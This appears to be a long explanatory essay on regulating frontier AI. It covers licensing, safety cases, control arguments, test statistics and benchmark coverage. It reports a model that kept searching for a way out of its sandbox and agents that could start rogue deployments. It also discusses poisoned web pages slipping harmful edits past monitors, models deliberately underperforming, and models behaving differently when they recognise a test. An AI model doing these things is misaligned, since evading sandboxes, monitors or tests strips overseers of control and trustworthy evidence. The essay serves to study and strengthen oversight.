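A harder objection to answer is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies below the trigger. Ball estimated in 2025 that better algorithms and cheaper computing would cut the cost of a given capability to about a tenth within roughly a year. If that continued, a capability that cost $1 billion to develop would cost about $10 million two years later, far below the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier, but maintain that the leading companies would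 need special supervision anyway, because new dangers are likely to appear there first.

The duties could be light or heavy, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose among the possibilities. At a minimum, companies would disclose their riskiest activities. A stricter law might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the most dangerous decisions. The strictest model they mention is nuclear power, with its continuous inspections, security clearances and operating licences for each site. A law that copied the operating licences would go beyond supervision.

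### What a gate could examine

Smith would attach conditions to a licence, including secure facilities, protection against disloyal staff, regular tests during training and monitoring after release. Yudkowsky (2022) gives a more demanding list in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human abilities across most fields. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, wrote the document in 2017 for a researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would look like, not as a plan for licensing. He didn't explain how an outsider would check his conditions, but some ways to check them are fairly clear.

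| Dimension | What Yudkowsky considers adequate | What an examiner could check |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone with final authority understands how hard and dangerous it is to control AGI | Contracts and voting rights; understanding only through interviews |
| Closure | All staff accept secrecy, and each sees only what the work requires | Access records |
| Operational security | Even a major government couldn't quietly steal the code without unusual effort | Buildings, computers, staff vetting, mock break-ins |
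| Commitment to the common good | Leaders have explicit long-term commitments to humanity and put avoiding harm first | Company charter and past decisions |
| Alignment mindset | A technical leader can invent deep new safety measures and has the power to impose them | Past research, if the examiner can judge it |
| Resources | The project is two years ahead of everyone else | Spending and hardware; rivals' progress is largely secret |

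Security is the easiest of these to turn into a licence condition. An examiner can check whether the server room is cut off from the internet and hire people to try to break in. Resources would make a strange condition, because the requirement is a two-year lead over all other projects, and at most one project can have that. Yudkowsky wanted the lead so that a careful project would have time to slow down, which makes sense as advice to a single project but not as a rule for an industry.

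*Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, and Yudkowsky regards the mindset for it as the hardest requirement to meet. He argues that people with only ordinary caution may be unable to recognise someone who thinks more deeply about the danger, and that people with no caution can't tell useful worry from empty statements about safety. In 2017 he thought that a new project would essentially have to trust him or his colleague Nate Soares to get this right, but a regulator can't write trust in particular people into a statute. If he is right about how hard the mindset is to recognise, controlling who may build would require examiners who already had it, and someone would first have to recognise them.

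Yudkowsky also requires a project to be adequate on every dimension, so strong security wouldn't make up for an ignorant board. A merged project generally has the weaker of the two original standards on each dimension, which suggests that a licensing agency should reassess a project after a takeover. MIRI wrote in 2017 that it believed no existing project met all of its adequacy conditions, which closely matched Yudkowsky's. If so, requiring all of them for a license would have barred every existing project.

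The list's value depends on how well such qualities predict safe products. The US Food and Drug Administration explored this question in a precertification pilot for makers of medical software.

### Builders who never apply

Kapoor and Narayanan's other main objection is that malicious developers would ignore a licensing law. Governments could require data centres to report customers who use a great deal of computing power, but the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling. The computing power needed to train an image classifier to the same standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that training Falcon, a leading open model at the time, would cost less than $1 million. Inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller users of computing power in every country. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that licensing would delay malicious developers by a few years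 at most.

Wheeler draws a similar lesson from pirate radio. The FCC shut down one unlicensed station that consisted of a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Open AI models are free to download and modify, so he warns that "pirate AI" is possible too. Their users may have less powerful systems than licensed companies, but they can still commit fraud or spread fake videos.

These objections are strong against a licence for all AI but weaker against one for frontier models only. Someone working at home can copy last year's model, but training next year's still takes a large, expensive data centre that is hard to hide. With only a handful of companies to watch, an agency could inspect each closely. Smith's licence for data centres would add a second check, because a developer without permission to train would also need a data centre owner willing to break the law. Other countries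 could still allow training that the licensing country forbids.

A licence may also be worthwhile because it gives governments a few years to prepare. Ball argues that by monitoring the most advanced AI, governments can see what many more people, including criminals, will soon be able to do. They could use the time to strengthen hospitals, power grids and other essential services. If they didn't, the licence would mostly have delayed the danger.

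The delay also depends on licensed companies keeping the weights of their most dangerous models private. If one company published them, anyone with enough hardware could run the model without a licence. A frontier licence would therefore probably have to restrict publication, which would reduce competition from open models and strengthen the incumbents that Wheeler worries about.

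## The case for examining each design

The main argument for individual review is that a licensed company can still build a dangerous model, and standard tests may miss the danger. People write standard tests to find failures they have seen or imagined, usually in earlier systems. A new design can fail in a way peculiar to it, which existing tests may not check for.

OpenAI ran into this problem with a model trained to work alone for very long periods. According to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI gave some employees monitored access to the model and saw failures that its existing tests had missed. Earlier models had stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, but the new model often kept looking for a way out. The sandbox had seemed adequate partly because earlier models gave up. A reviewer who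 asked why the sandbox would hold this particular model might have noticed the assumption that it would give up too.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and strengthened its monitoring. A supporter of standard tests can fairly say that the new tests will catch the same failures in later models, though they came too late for this one. However, OpenAI found the problem by watching the model work, so the episode is stronger evidence that testing has a gap than that reviewers can fill it.

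Individual review also puts the burden of proof on the developer. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or release. A design that nobody can explain should fail individual review even if nobody has found a fault in it, whereas it would pass a review based only on tests if the chosen questions exposed no fault.

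### How a safety case works

Engineers in safety-critical industries used safety cases before AI developers did, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Six British industries use them. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps a developer could follow to write one for advanced AI. The paper focuses on catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, but the steps also suit smaller harms, such as those the maintenance agent could cause.

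The developer first defines the whole system and its setting. For the maintenance agent, that means all three agents, the monitor and the engineers who respond to alarms. The developer also says how long the case will hold, perhaps six months, after which reviewers would have to assess the system again.

The company next specifies which outcomes are unacceptable, because "the agent is safe" is too vague to check. It might name two: the agent destroys customer records, or it deploys code that gives an outsider a hidden way into the company's servers. It also limits the probability of each, for example to 2% over six months for the second. As in aviation, worse outcomes should have lower limits, and Clymer and colleagues mention 0.1% as a possible limit for a catastrophe.

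In the third step, the developer justifies its assumptions about the setting. The company might claim that only its employees can change the agent's instructions and that the agent can't read the password to the customer database. It would also have to admit that strangers write the web pages the search agent reads.

The developer then divides the system into parts small enough to analyse. It makes sense to treat the coding agent and its monitor as one part, because the monitor's only function is to block that agent's harmful actions. The search agent and the checking agent are each a separate part.

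In the fifth step, the developer asks how each part could cause an unacceptable outcome without meaningful help from the others, and argues that this is unlikely enough. In the sixth, the developer does the same for harms that arise when the parts interact. A poisoned web page is one example, because it does harm only if both the monitor and the checking agent miss the edit it leads to. To help reviewers follow the argument, Clymer and colleagues recommend drawing it as a chart that links each claim to the claims supporting it.

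### Four kinds of argument

For the fifth and sixth steps, Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments into four kinds. One is the inability argument, which Anthropic and OpenAI use for the worst biological dangers. This argument depends on a red team, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The team doesn't have to find every way of using the system, but it has to be about as inventive as the people who might misuse it.

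*Control* arguments apply to systems that could cause harm if left alone. The developer claims that restrictions or monitoring will prevent that harm. Testers assume the model or its users will try their best to get around these measures, then check whether the best available attempts succeed.

A *trustworthiness* argument is the stronger claim that a system won't cause harm even though it could, because it reliably behaves as intended. This is harder to support. Some inputs that lead to disaster may be too rare to appear in testing but common enough to appear among millions of users. A model might also behave well only while it waits for a good opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues thought in 2024 that ruling this out would probably require fundamental research advances.

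Under *deference*, reviewers accept an AI adviser's judgement that another system is safe, much as regulators rely on human experts. Somebody must first show that the adviser is competent and trustworthy, so deference can't replace the third kind of argument.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through the four in this order as AI becomes more capable. Anthropic has sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model near the middle of that progression. Its developers can't rule out that the model could cause a catastrophe or deliberately do badly on tests of its abilities, so they can't rely on inability. Clymer and colleagues also rated 16 example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give, and whether they would still work for very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three.

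*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows how detailed a trustworthiness argument can be. In debate, AI systems argue against each other and people judge the result, which is meant to reward correct answers. The developer would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has come close to an equilibrium, where no debater could do better by changing its strategy.
2. A system near that equilibrium makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases, *ε′*.
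3. Continued training during use won't push the error rate above a limit, *ε*.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome if its error rate is *ε*.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A reviewer would check the first by studying the training run. The fourth depends on the system's job. It could be true of a model used as a research assistant whose occasional wrong answers do little damage and false of the same model in a job where one mistake is fatal, even though its benchmark score would be the same in both jobs.

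### A case for the maintenance agent

The company's argument might look like this, with invented figures.

| Claim | Evidence | How a reviewer might attack it |
|---|---|---|
| None of the agents can delete customer records | None of them has the database password | Search old files for the password and look for other routes to the data |
| The search agent can't change code by itself | It can only read pages and return text | Try to make it run a command |
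| The monitor blocks harmful edits | It blocked 196 of 200 harmful edits in a trial | Write edits that look routine |
| The checking agent catches harmful edits too | It caught 180 of the same 200 | Find edits that get past both checks |

All four are control arguments. An inability argument wouldn't work, since any agent that can write good code can also write vulnerable code.

The company then combines the last two rows by multiplying the monitor's 2% miss rate by the checking agent's 10%, and concludes that 0.2% of harmful edits, or 1 in 500, will get past both. It expects poisoned web pages to cause the coding agent to make five harmful edits in six months. The chance that at least one gets past both is then 1 − 0.998⁵, or about 1%, which is within the 2% limit.

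Multiplying the two checks' miss rates is valid only if the checks fail independently. Suppose an attacker's page looks like official documentation, and both the monitor and the checking agent tend to accept edits that follow the documentation. Both checks can then miss the same edit for the same reason, which is called a common-cause failure. In the worst case, every edit that gets past the monitor also gets past the checking agent. One harmful edit in 50 then gets through, and the chance of a break-in over six months is 1 − 0.98⁵, or nearly 10%.

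The checking agent caught all four of the edits that the monitor missed in the trial, but four are far too few to establish how often a harmful edit would get past both checks. To be 95% confident that no more than 1 in 500 would, testers would need to try about 1,500 harmful edits without a single joint failure, and those edits would have to resemble the ones a real attacker would use. An attacker might also spread the hole across three edits. With OpenAI's long-running model, steps that looked acceptable one at a time had added up to an outcome nobody would approve.

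The company could change the design instead of running a much larger trial. It could require an engineer to approve any edit to the login code, or let the search agent read only pages from an approved list. The reviewer found where the design is weak by challenging the argument, and a score for the whole system is much less help in finding such weaknesses. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues observe in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that when an agent does better or worse, evaluators have trouble telling which component is responsible.

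A reviewer still had to think of fake documentation to find the weakness. Individual review doesn't remove the need to foresee failures, but it lets the reviewer think about the parts and connections of a specific design, whereas the people who wrote a general test had to write questions for systems they hadn't seen.

The arithmetic is also somewhat suspect. Clymer and colleagues make numerical probabilities optional, and *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any method of calculating confidence in an assurance argument is trustworthy in practice. Supporters of these methods usually offer an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment. The company's 1% is an answer of this kind. The calculation is more useful for showing how much the result depends on independence than for estimating the risk.

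### Reviews of this kind today

Some AI developers now write risk reports assessing the dangers of their own models and explaining why they consider them tolerable. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, publishes reviews of these risk assessments. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that such work cover a developer's internal incidents, whether its agents could get away with serious harm, how far AI is speeding up its research, and whether training may have suppressed the signs of worse problems. A clean test result could not settle the last question, because a model whose training had suppressed those signs might also pass.

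*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, shows what examining the reasons involves. OpenAI had discovered that in some of its training, automated graders had accidentally scored models' chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. A model might learn from this to write reasoning that scores well, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would then miss bad intentions. OpenAI presented evidence that the accident had done no such damage, and the reviewer went through that evidence and mostly agreed. Someone who had seen only the models' test scores would have had no reason to ask whether the damage had occurred.

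METR led a larger exercise in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published the results in May. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave the evaluators access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored them. METR wanted to know whether the companies' own agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It organised the evidence like a criminal case:

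- *Means* covered the harmful actions the agents were capable of.
- *Motive* covered whether they might attempt them.
- *Opportunity* covered whether an attempt could succeed against the company's safeguards.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one highly robust against efforts to stop it. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. A capability test would have covered only the means, but METR also examined the models' tendencies and the monitoring around them, so it could reach a conclusion about the actual danger.

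METR calls the exercise entity-based because it examined companies and wasn't tied to the release of any model, so it closely resembles individual review but isn't a pure example of it. Participation was voluntary, and a company could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR reported redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can carry out such a review, but because no company needed METR's approval to continue, it is weak evidence that the review will change what a developer does.

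On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that the company require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI described full safety cases as something to work towards. It conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

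The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises OpenAI's guidelines for safer training. Under these guidelines, developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, keep graders from seeing a model's reasoning, and track how often models recognise tests. They should also use partly trained models to attack the sandboxes and find gaps, store records where no agent can alter them, and run a live monitor that can pause training automatically. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of the finished model.

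These precautions are sensible, but they aren't yet a safety case, because a company could follow every one without explaining why they are enough for the model it is about to train. To make that case, OpenAI would have to explain, for instance, how the model might escape the sandbox, how likely the monitor is to miss the attempt, and why the remaining risk is acceptable. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, made a similar judgement in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He wasn't sure that the proposal would be enough but thought that carrying it out in full would be a very large improvement.

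OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases by 18 November. It also required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. OpenAI relies mostly on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and gives alignment more weight as the model gains wider access. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, it starts with control and adds trustworthiness later. OpenAI still writes its own safety cases and decides whether to accept them, though a committee of its foundation's board may oversee those decisions.

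### Before the final version

The timing of these reviews matters as well as their content. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, made this argument a day after OpenAI published its guidelines. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is inadequate.

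A company may use a model internally long before releasing it. By the time outsiders test the final version, a misaligned model could already have started a rogue deployment or tampered with the training of its successor. Apollo adds that tests of a final version could not have caught the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

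Apollo also argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Two companies could run identical models, one with monitors on every copy and staff who respond to alarms within minutes, the other with gaps in its monitoring and nobody on duty at night. The models would get the same test scores, but the risks would be very different.

The remaining reason is *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that can tell tests from ordinary use may behave better in the tests.

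The point about internal use is more a reason to test earlier than to reject standard tests. Developers can run these tests on early versions, and OpenAI required an alignment evaluation of Astra before employees could use it more widely. The point about procedures better supports individual review, because reviewers must judge how well a particular model and the arrangements around it fit together. It also supports supervising the company, since the same monitors and staff may be responsible for many models.

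Two days later, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims about subversion that a developer should be able to make. Subversion here means a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it or its successors.

| Claim | Evidence a reviewer would need |
|---|---|
| Training didn't reward subversion | Training tasks, rewards and earlier versions of the model |
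| Strong tests find no tendency towards subversion | The model and enough time to test it |
| The model never attempted subversion during internal use | Records of what it did inside the company |
| Monitors would detect subversive reasoning | The model's reasoning and the monitors |

Someone with only the final model could test the second claim and part of the fourth. The first and third concern past events in training or at the company, which no experiment on the model can fully establish. Apollo stands to gain from this argument, because it does the kind of work it recommends and has since begun a pilot inside OpenAI. But any reviewer would need records of these events.

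### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

Whoever writes a safety case sets out to show that a system is safe, and usually works for the company that wants to use it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that this invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The safety case may then leave out an important danger, and evaluators who follow its argument step by step may not notice. The maintenance company, for example, had no incentive to question a multiplication that put its product within the limit.

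The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes him calling it "virtually worthless as a safety tool". A paper on the oil and gas industry from the MIT Energy Initiative describes the wider problem as a paperwork culture, in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safe.

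Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who defend safety cases, reject some criticisms for resting on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. A case begun early can still change the design, as the attack on the maintenance agent's case did. But all three consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

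A contributor to a mailing list for safety engineers disagreed with Leveson, based on experience. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* describes companies that present the same case for the same equipment to both civil aviation authorities and assessors who require safety cases, and reports no systematic bias in how those assessors work. This is one person's impression of the assessors, and Leveson's objection applies at least as much to the people who write safety cases.

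Clymer and colleagues propose a more practical answer, which builds on a suggestion by Haddon-Cave. Independent experts would write a *risk case*, an argument that the system is dangerous, and evaluators would hear both sides over several rounds of argument. Some of the exchange would take place in person, much as outside experts debate a new drug at US Food and Drug Administration advisory committee meetings. Regulators could fund the opposing experts so that at least as much skilled effort goes into attacking the design as into defending it. Auditors would keep checking the case after release and withdraw approval if new evidence undermined it.

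This answer is persuasive because it doesn't require unbiased authors. A team rewarded for finding failures would have immediately challenged the maintenance company's multiplication. But it requires opponents who know the system almost as well as its developer, and it could double the expert work for each design. It also requires an evaluator willing to refuse approval. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists dependence on the regulatory culture among the main criticisms of the method.

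Standard tests have an advantage here because a developer can still fail one after fixing the questions and the passing score, whereas someone writing an argument can keep revising it until it reaches the conclusion they want. A safety case is more convincing if its crucial steps rest on tests whose results its writer couldn't arrange. In the maintenance agent's case, the opposing experts should write the harmful edits, not the company.

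## What passing a set of tests can show

Passing a test may show less than it appears to, even when the developer couldn't arrange the result. The system may be safe, but it may also have a fault that was too rare to appear in the trials or that no question covered, or it may behave better in tests than in use. Statisticians can calculate the effect of rare faults fairly exactly, but the other two problems require more judgement.

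### Rare failures

Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of requests, and each request is independent of the others. It gets through one trial without failing with probability 1 − *p*, and through *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If testers see no failures, they can ask how high *p* could be before a clean run became implausible. They often draw the line at 5%:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

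*p ≈ 3/n*

This is the *rule of three*. If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than one run in twenty would be clean, so testers can be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than that. Under this rule, the maintenance agent's safety case needs 1,500 harmful edits, because 3/1,500 is 1 in 500.

A system that passes a thousand trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.3%. The rate may be far lower or even zero, but the trials can't show that. At a million uses a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 daily failures. To be confident that the rate is no higher than one in a million, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

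Tests are much better at ruling out common failures than rare ones. A system that fails once in every hundred requests on average has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of completing a thousand trials without a failure. For a customer-service agent whose worst mistake is an unnecessary refund, a thousand realistic trials may be enough.

Three million trials can also be feasible, because developers can run many copies of an AI model at once. If each trial were a short question that cost one cent to ask and mark, for example, the test would cost $30,000. Running this many trials is harder when agents must carry out longer tasks. If each task took an hour, a thousand copies working continuously would need about four months, and someone would still have to decide whether each result was acceptable.

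The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Attackers don't choose their requests at random, and one who finds a phrase that defeats a safeguard can use it every time. A failure rate of one in a million ordinary requests therefore gives little assurance against attack. Strictly speaking, a repaired or updated system is also a new system, so its count of clean trials returns to zero. This is a difficulty for AI developers because they change their models so often.

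### Lessons from flight software

Engineers ran into the same difficulty with software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long NASA would have to test a program whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. A program that just met this limit would run for ten billion hours on average before failing, so testers with one copy would wait over a million years to see a failure, and testers with 10,000 copies would wait 114 years.

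Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could shorten the wait by fixing faults as they appeared and projecting the improvement forward. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target. The last would be so rare that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

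They found one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day in use but testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing to the same target takes only about 1.3 years. A flight control system can't benefit, because it receives inputs too fast. Some AI systems might, such as a model that a hospital consults once a day, but only if testers could produce hundreds of millions of realistic cases and mark the answers.

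Littlewood reaches a similar conclusion in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describing the levels of reliability that anyone can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014) is more hopeful. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* shows that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore warns that where they can, a company that merely follows a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

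These calculations treat the program as a black box, judged only by its outputs. An engineer may still be able to establish a very low risk in some other way. For example, a reviewer who confirms that the maintenance agent has no route to the customer database learns more about the risk that it will delete customer records than a million trial requests could show.

### Why no checker works for every program

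Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits how far reviewers can avoid sampling by having a computer analyse a system's code and decide whether the system is safe. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, not how they are written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can check for it and always finish with the correct answer for every program.

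No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever send the command "delete". Suppose one could. We could then take any program P, block everything it sends, and add a final instruction that sends "delete" once P has finished. The modified program would send the command only if P finishes, so the checker could tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

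The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially one they wrote with a proof in mind. If a program adds up a hundred numbers and contains no instruction that could delete anything, a short argument proves that it won't delete anything. A checker can also return "don't know". A reviewer who rejects every design that the checker can't prove safe would never pass a design that lacks the safety property being checked, but would reject some designs that have it, perhaps a great many.

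Strictly, Rice's theorem concerns programs with unlimited memory and time, whereas a language model does a limited amount of arithmetic for each word it produces. Critics of AI verification therefore overstate their case if they cite the theorem as proof that nobody can verify an AI model. Someone could in principle try every possible input, but a model that recognises 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible requests of 1,000 tokens each, far too many to test in practice.

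A second practical obstacle is that a proof needs an exact statement of what the system must never do. Engineers can write one for "never sends a command to this database", but nobody has yet written one for "never helps someone to do harm". Individual reviewers have the same problem, so the theorem is no reason to prefer them to standard tests. It is a reason to choose designs whose dangerous parts are simple enough to prove something about.

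### What the questions leave out

A test can also miss a danger that none of its questions cover. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured this gap in the benchmarks that AI developers commonly report. They compared the benchmarks' questions with the Code of Practice for the EU's AI Act, which lists 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies that matter for large-scale risks.

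The researchers read the public documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used. They selected five and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions, for a total of 194,955 questions. Human experts labelled a sample of 597. To label the rest, the researchers tried three language models on the same sample and chose the one whose labels best matched the experts'.

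| Subject in the EU list | Questions that touch on it |
|---|---|
| Making things up ("hallucination") | Over 100,000 |
| Discriminatory bias | About 56,000 |
| Long-term planning | 851 |
| Cyberattacks | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 |
| Acting autonomously | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

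The three capabilities with no questions are central to scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Even the topics with many questions are tested less thoroughly than the counts suggest. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, where any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. The 813 questions supposedly about conflict with human intentions mostly test knowledge of ethical theories.

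The labelling model surely made some mistakes, but the gaps are too large for mistakes to explain. The choice of benchmarks is a more serious limitation. Prandi and colleagues left out the specialised evaluations that organisations such as METR and Apollo Research perform, and SecureBio's tests, even though both OpenAI and Anthropic had used the latter. Developers now run many tests of biological, hacking and research skills, so the zeros mean that a regulator couldn't have relied on a high score across these six well-known benchmarks, not that nobody tests for these dangers.

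Even benchmarks written specifically for safety mostly cover known risks. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) examined 210 of them and sorted each by how well its designers already understood the risk. In 170 cases, or 81%, the benchmark covered only known risks with triggers fixed in advance, such as a list of prompts that had defeated earlier safeguards. Another 33 searched for new forms of familiar problems, and only two looked for dangers that nobody had foreseen. The researchers call their counts indicative because they classified the benchmarks by hand, but many of those classifications could be wrong without changing the overall pattern.

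68% of the benchmarks consisted of single exchanges, so they couldn't show what happens when a user gradually persuades a model or an agent makes a series of decisions. 79% measured safety mainly by the share of answers that passed or failed, which treats all failures alike, although some do far more harm than others. Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguished degrees of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their scale.

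A pass rate also doesn't measure how often users make the requests being tested. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying a model's failure rate on each kind of request by how common that kind is in ordinary conversations. In their data, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of sexual ones. Out of a million ordinary requests, about 500 would concern self-harm, and the model would answer 11 of them. About 59,300 would be sexual, and it would answer roughly 9,000.

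The estimate is rough because the benchmark's prompts are deliberately harmful, while many real requests on the same subjects are not. A refusal rate also can't show whether 9,000 sexual answers are worse than 11 that might encourage someone to hurt themselves, so a reviewer would have to decide that.

### Answers and actions

Testers often ask a model what it would do instead of watching what it does. They might describe an AI that learns it is about to be replaced and could secretly copy itself, then ask the model whether it would make the copy. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that the answer is poor evidence of what an agent built on that model would do.

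The agent's situation would be very different from the one in a questionnaire. It would find the news about its replacement among lunch plans, office jokes and a fire safety policy, and would have to work out what the news meant. Nobody would offer it a choice between copying itself and doing nothing. It could run commands, see the results and try again, using a scaffold to structure its planning. A questionnaire also assumes that the model can predict its own behaviour and will report it honestly.

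Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary, and a bad answer to a questionnaire would still be a reason for concern. But a good answer from the maintenance agent's model would be weak evidence of what the agent would do with access to a company's code. Testers can address much of this criticism by giving the whole agent a realistic task in a sandbox, but they then have to consider whether the agent can tell that the task is a test.

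### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness has become easier to measure. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 records of ordinary use for *EvalDetectBench*. They showed these to 12 models and asked in several ways whether each record came from a test. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company did best.

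These scores show what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues didn't examine whether models consider the question unprompted or change their behaviour as a result. They found that every judge, regardless of who made it, rated records of Claude models as more like ordinary use, so part of the score depends on which model produced the records.

Some models mention unprompted that they might be in a test. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in its training and 80% later. These figures are a minimum for how often it recognised a test, because a model can recognise one without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six open models and found signals in all of them that separated tests from ordinary use fairly well.

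Whether this awareness changes behaviour is less clear. Several results suggest that it can:

- In an experiment in *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, researchers added a sentence telling each model that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The bias fell greatly in almost all of the models.
- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes earlier work by Schoen and colleagues, who inserted or removed thoughts about being tested in models' written reasoning. This changed how often the models acted covertly.
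- *SayDo* (2026) reports trials in which models received hazardous tasks for robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the trials where its reasoning showed suspicion of a test, and in 39% of the others.

The first two results are better evidence of cause and effect, because the researchers changed only the model's information or reasoning. Even so, telling a model that it is in a test may affect it more than its own suspicion would. In the robot result, suspicion may not have caused the safer behaviour, because an obviously dangerous task may both look like a test and be easier to refuse. In one of the robot trials, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct response, then carried out the instruction anyway.

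Knecht and colleagues, however, found that reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they had said they were being tested, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). That paper also cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a model with a high score for recognising tests has behaved deceptively in them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

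Developers can partly remedy this by making tests resemble ordinary use and checking whether they succeeded. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the Beam model mentioned being tested during safety evaluations and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in tests that tried to trick the model into ignoring its safeguards, where it sometimes remarked on the trick. This check is sensible, but it can't detect suspicion that the model leaves out of its reasoning.

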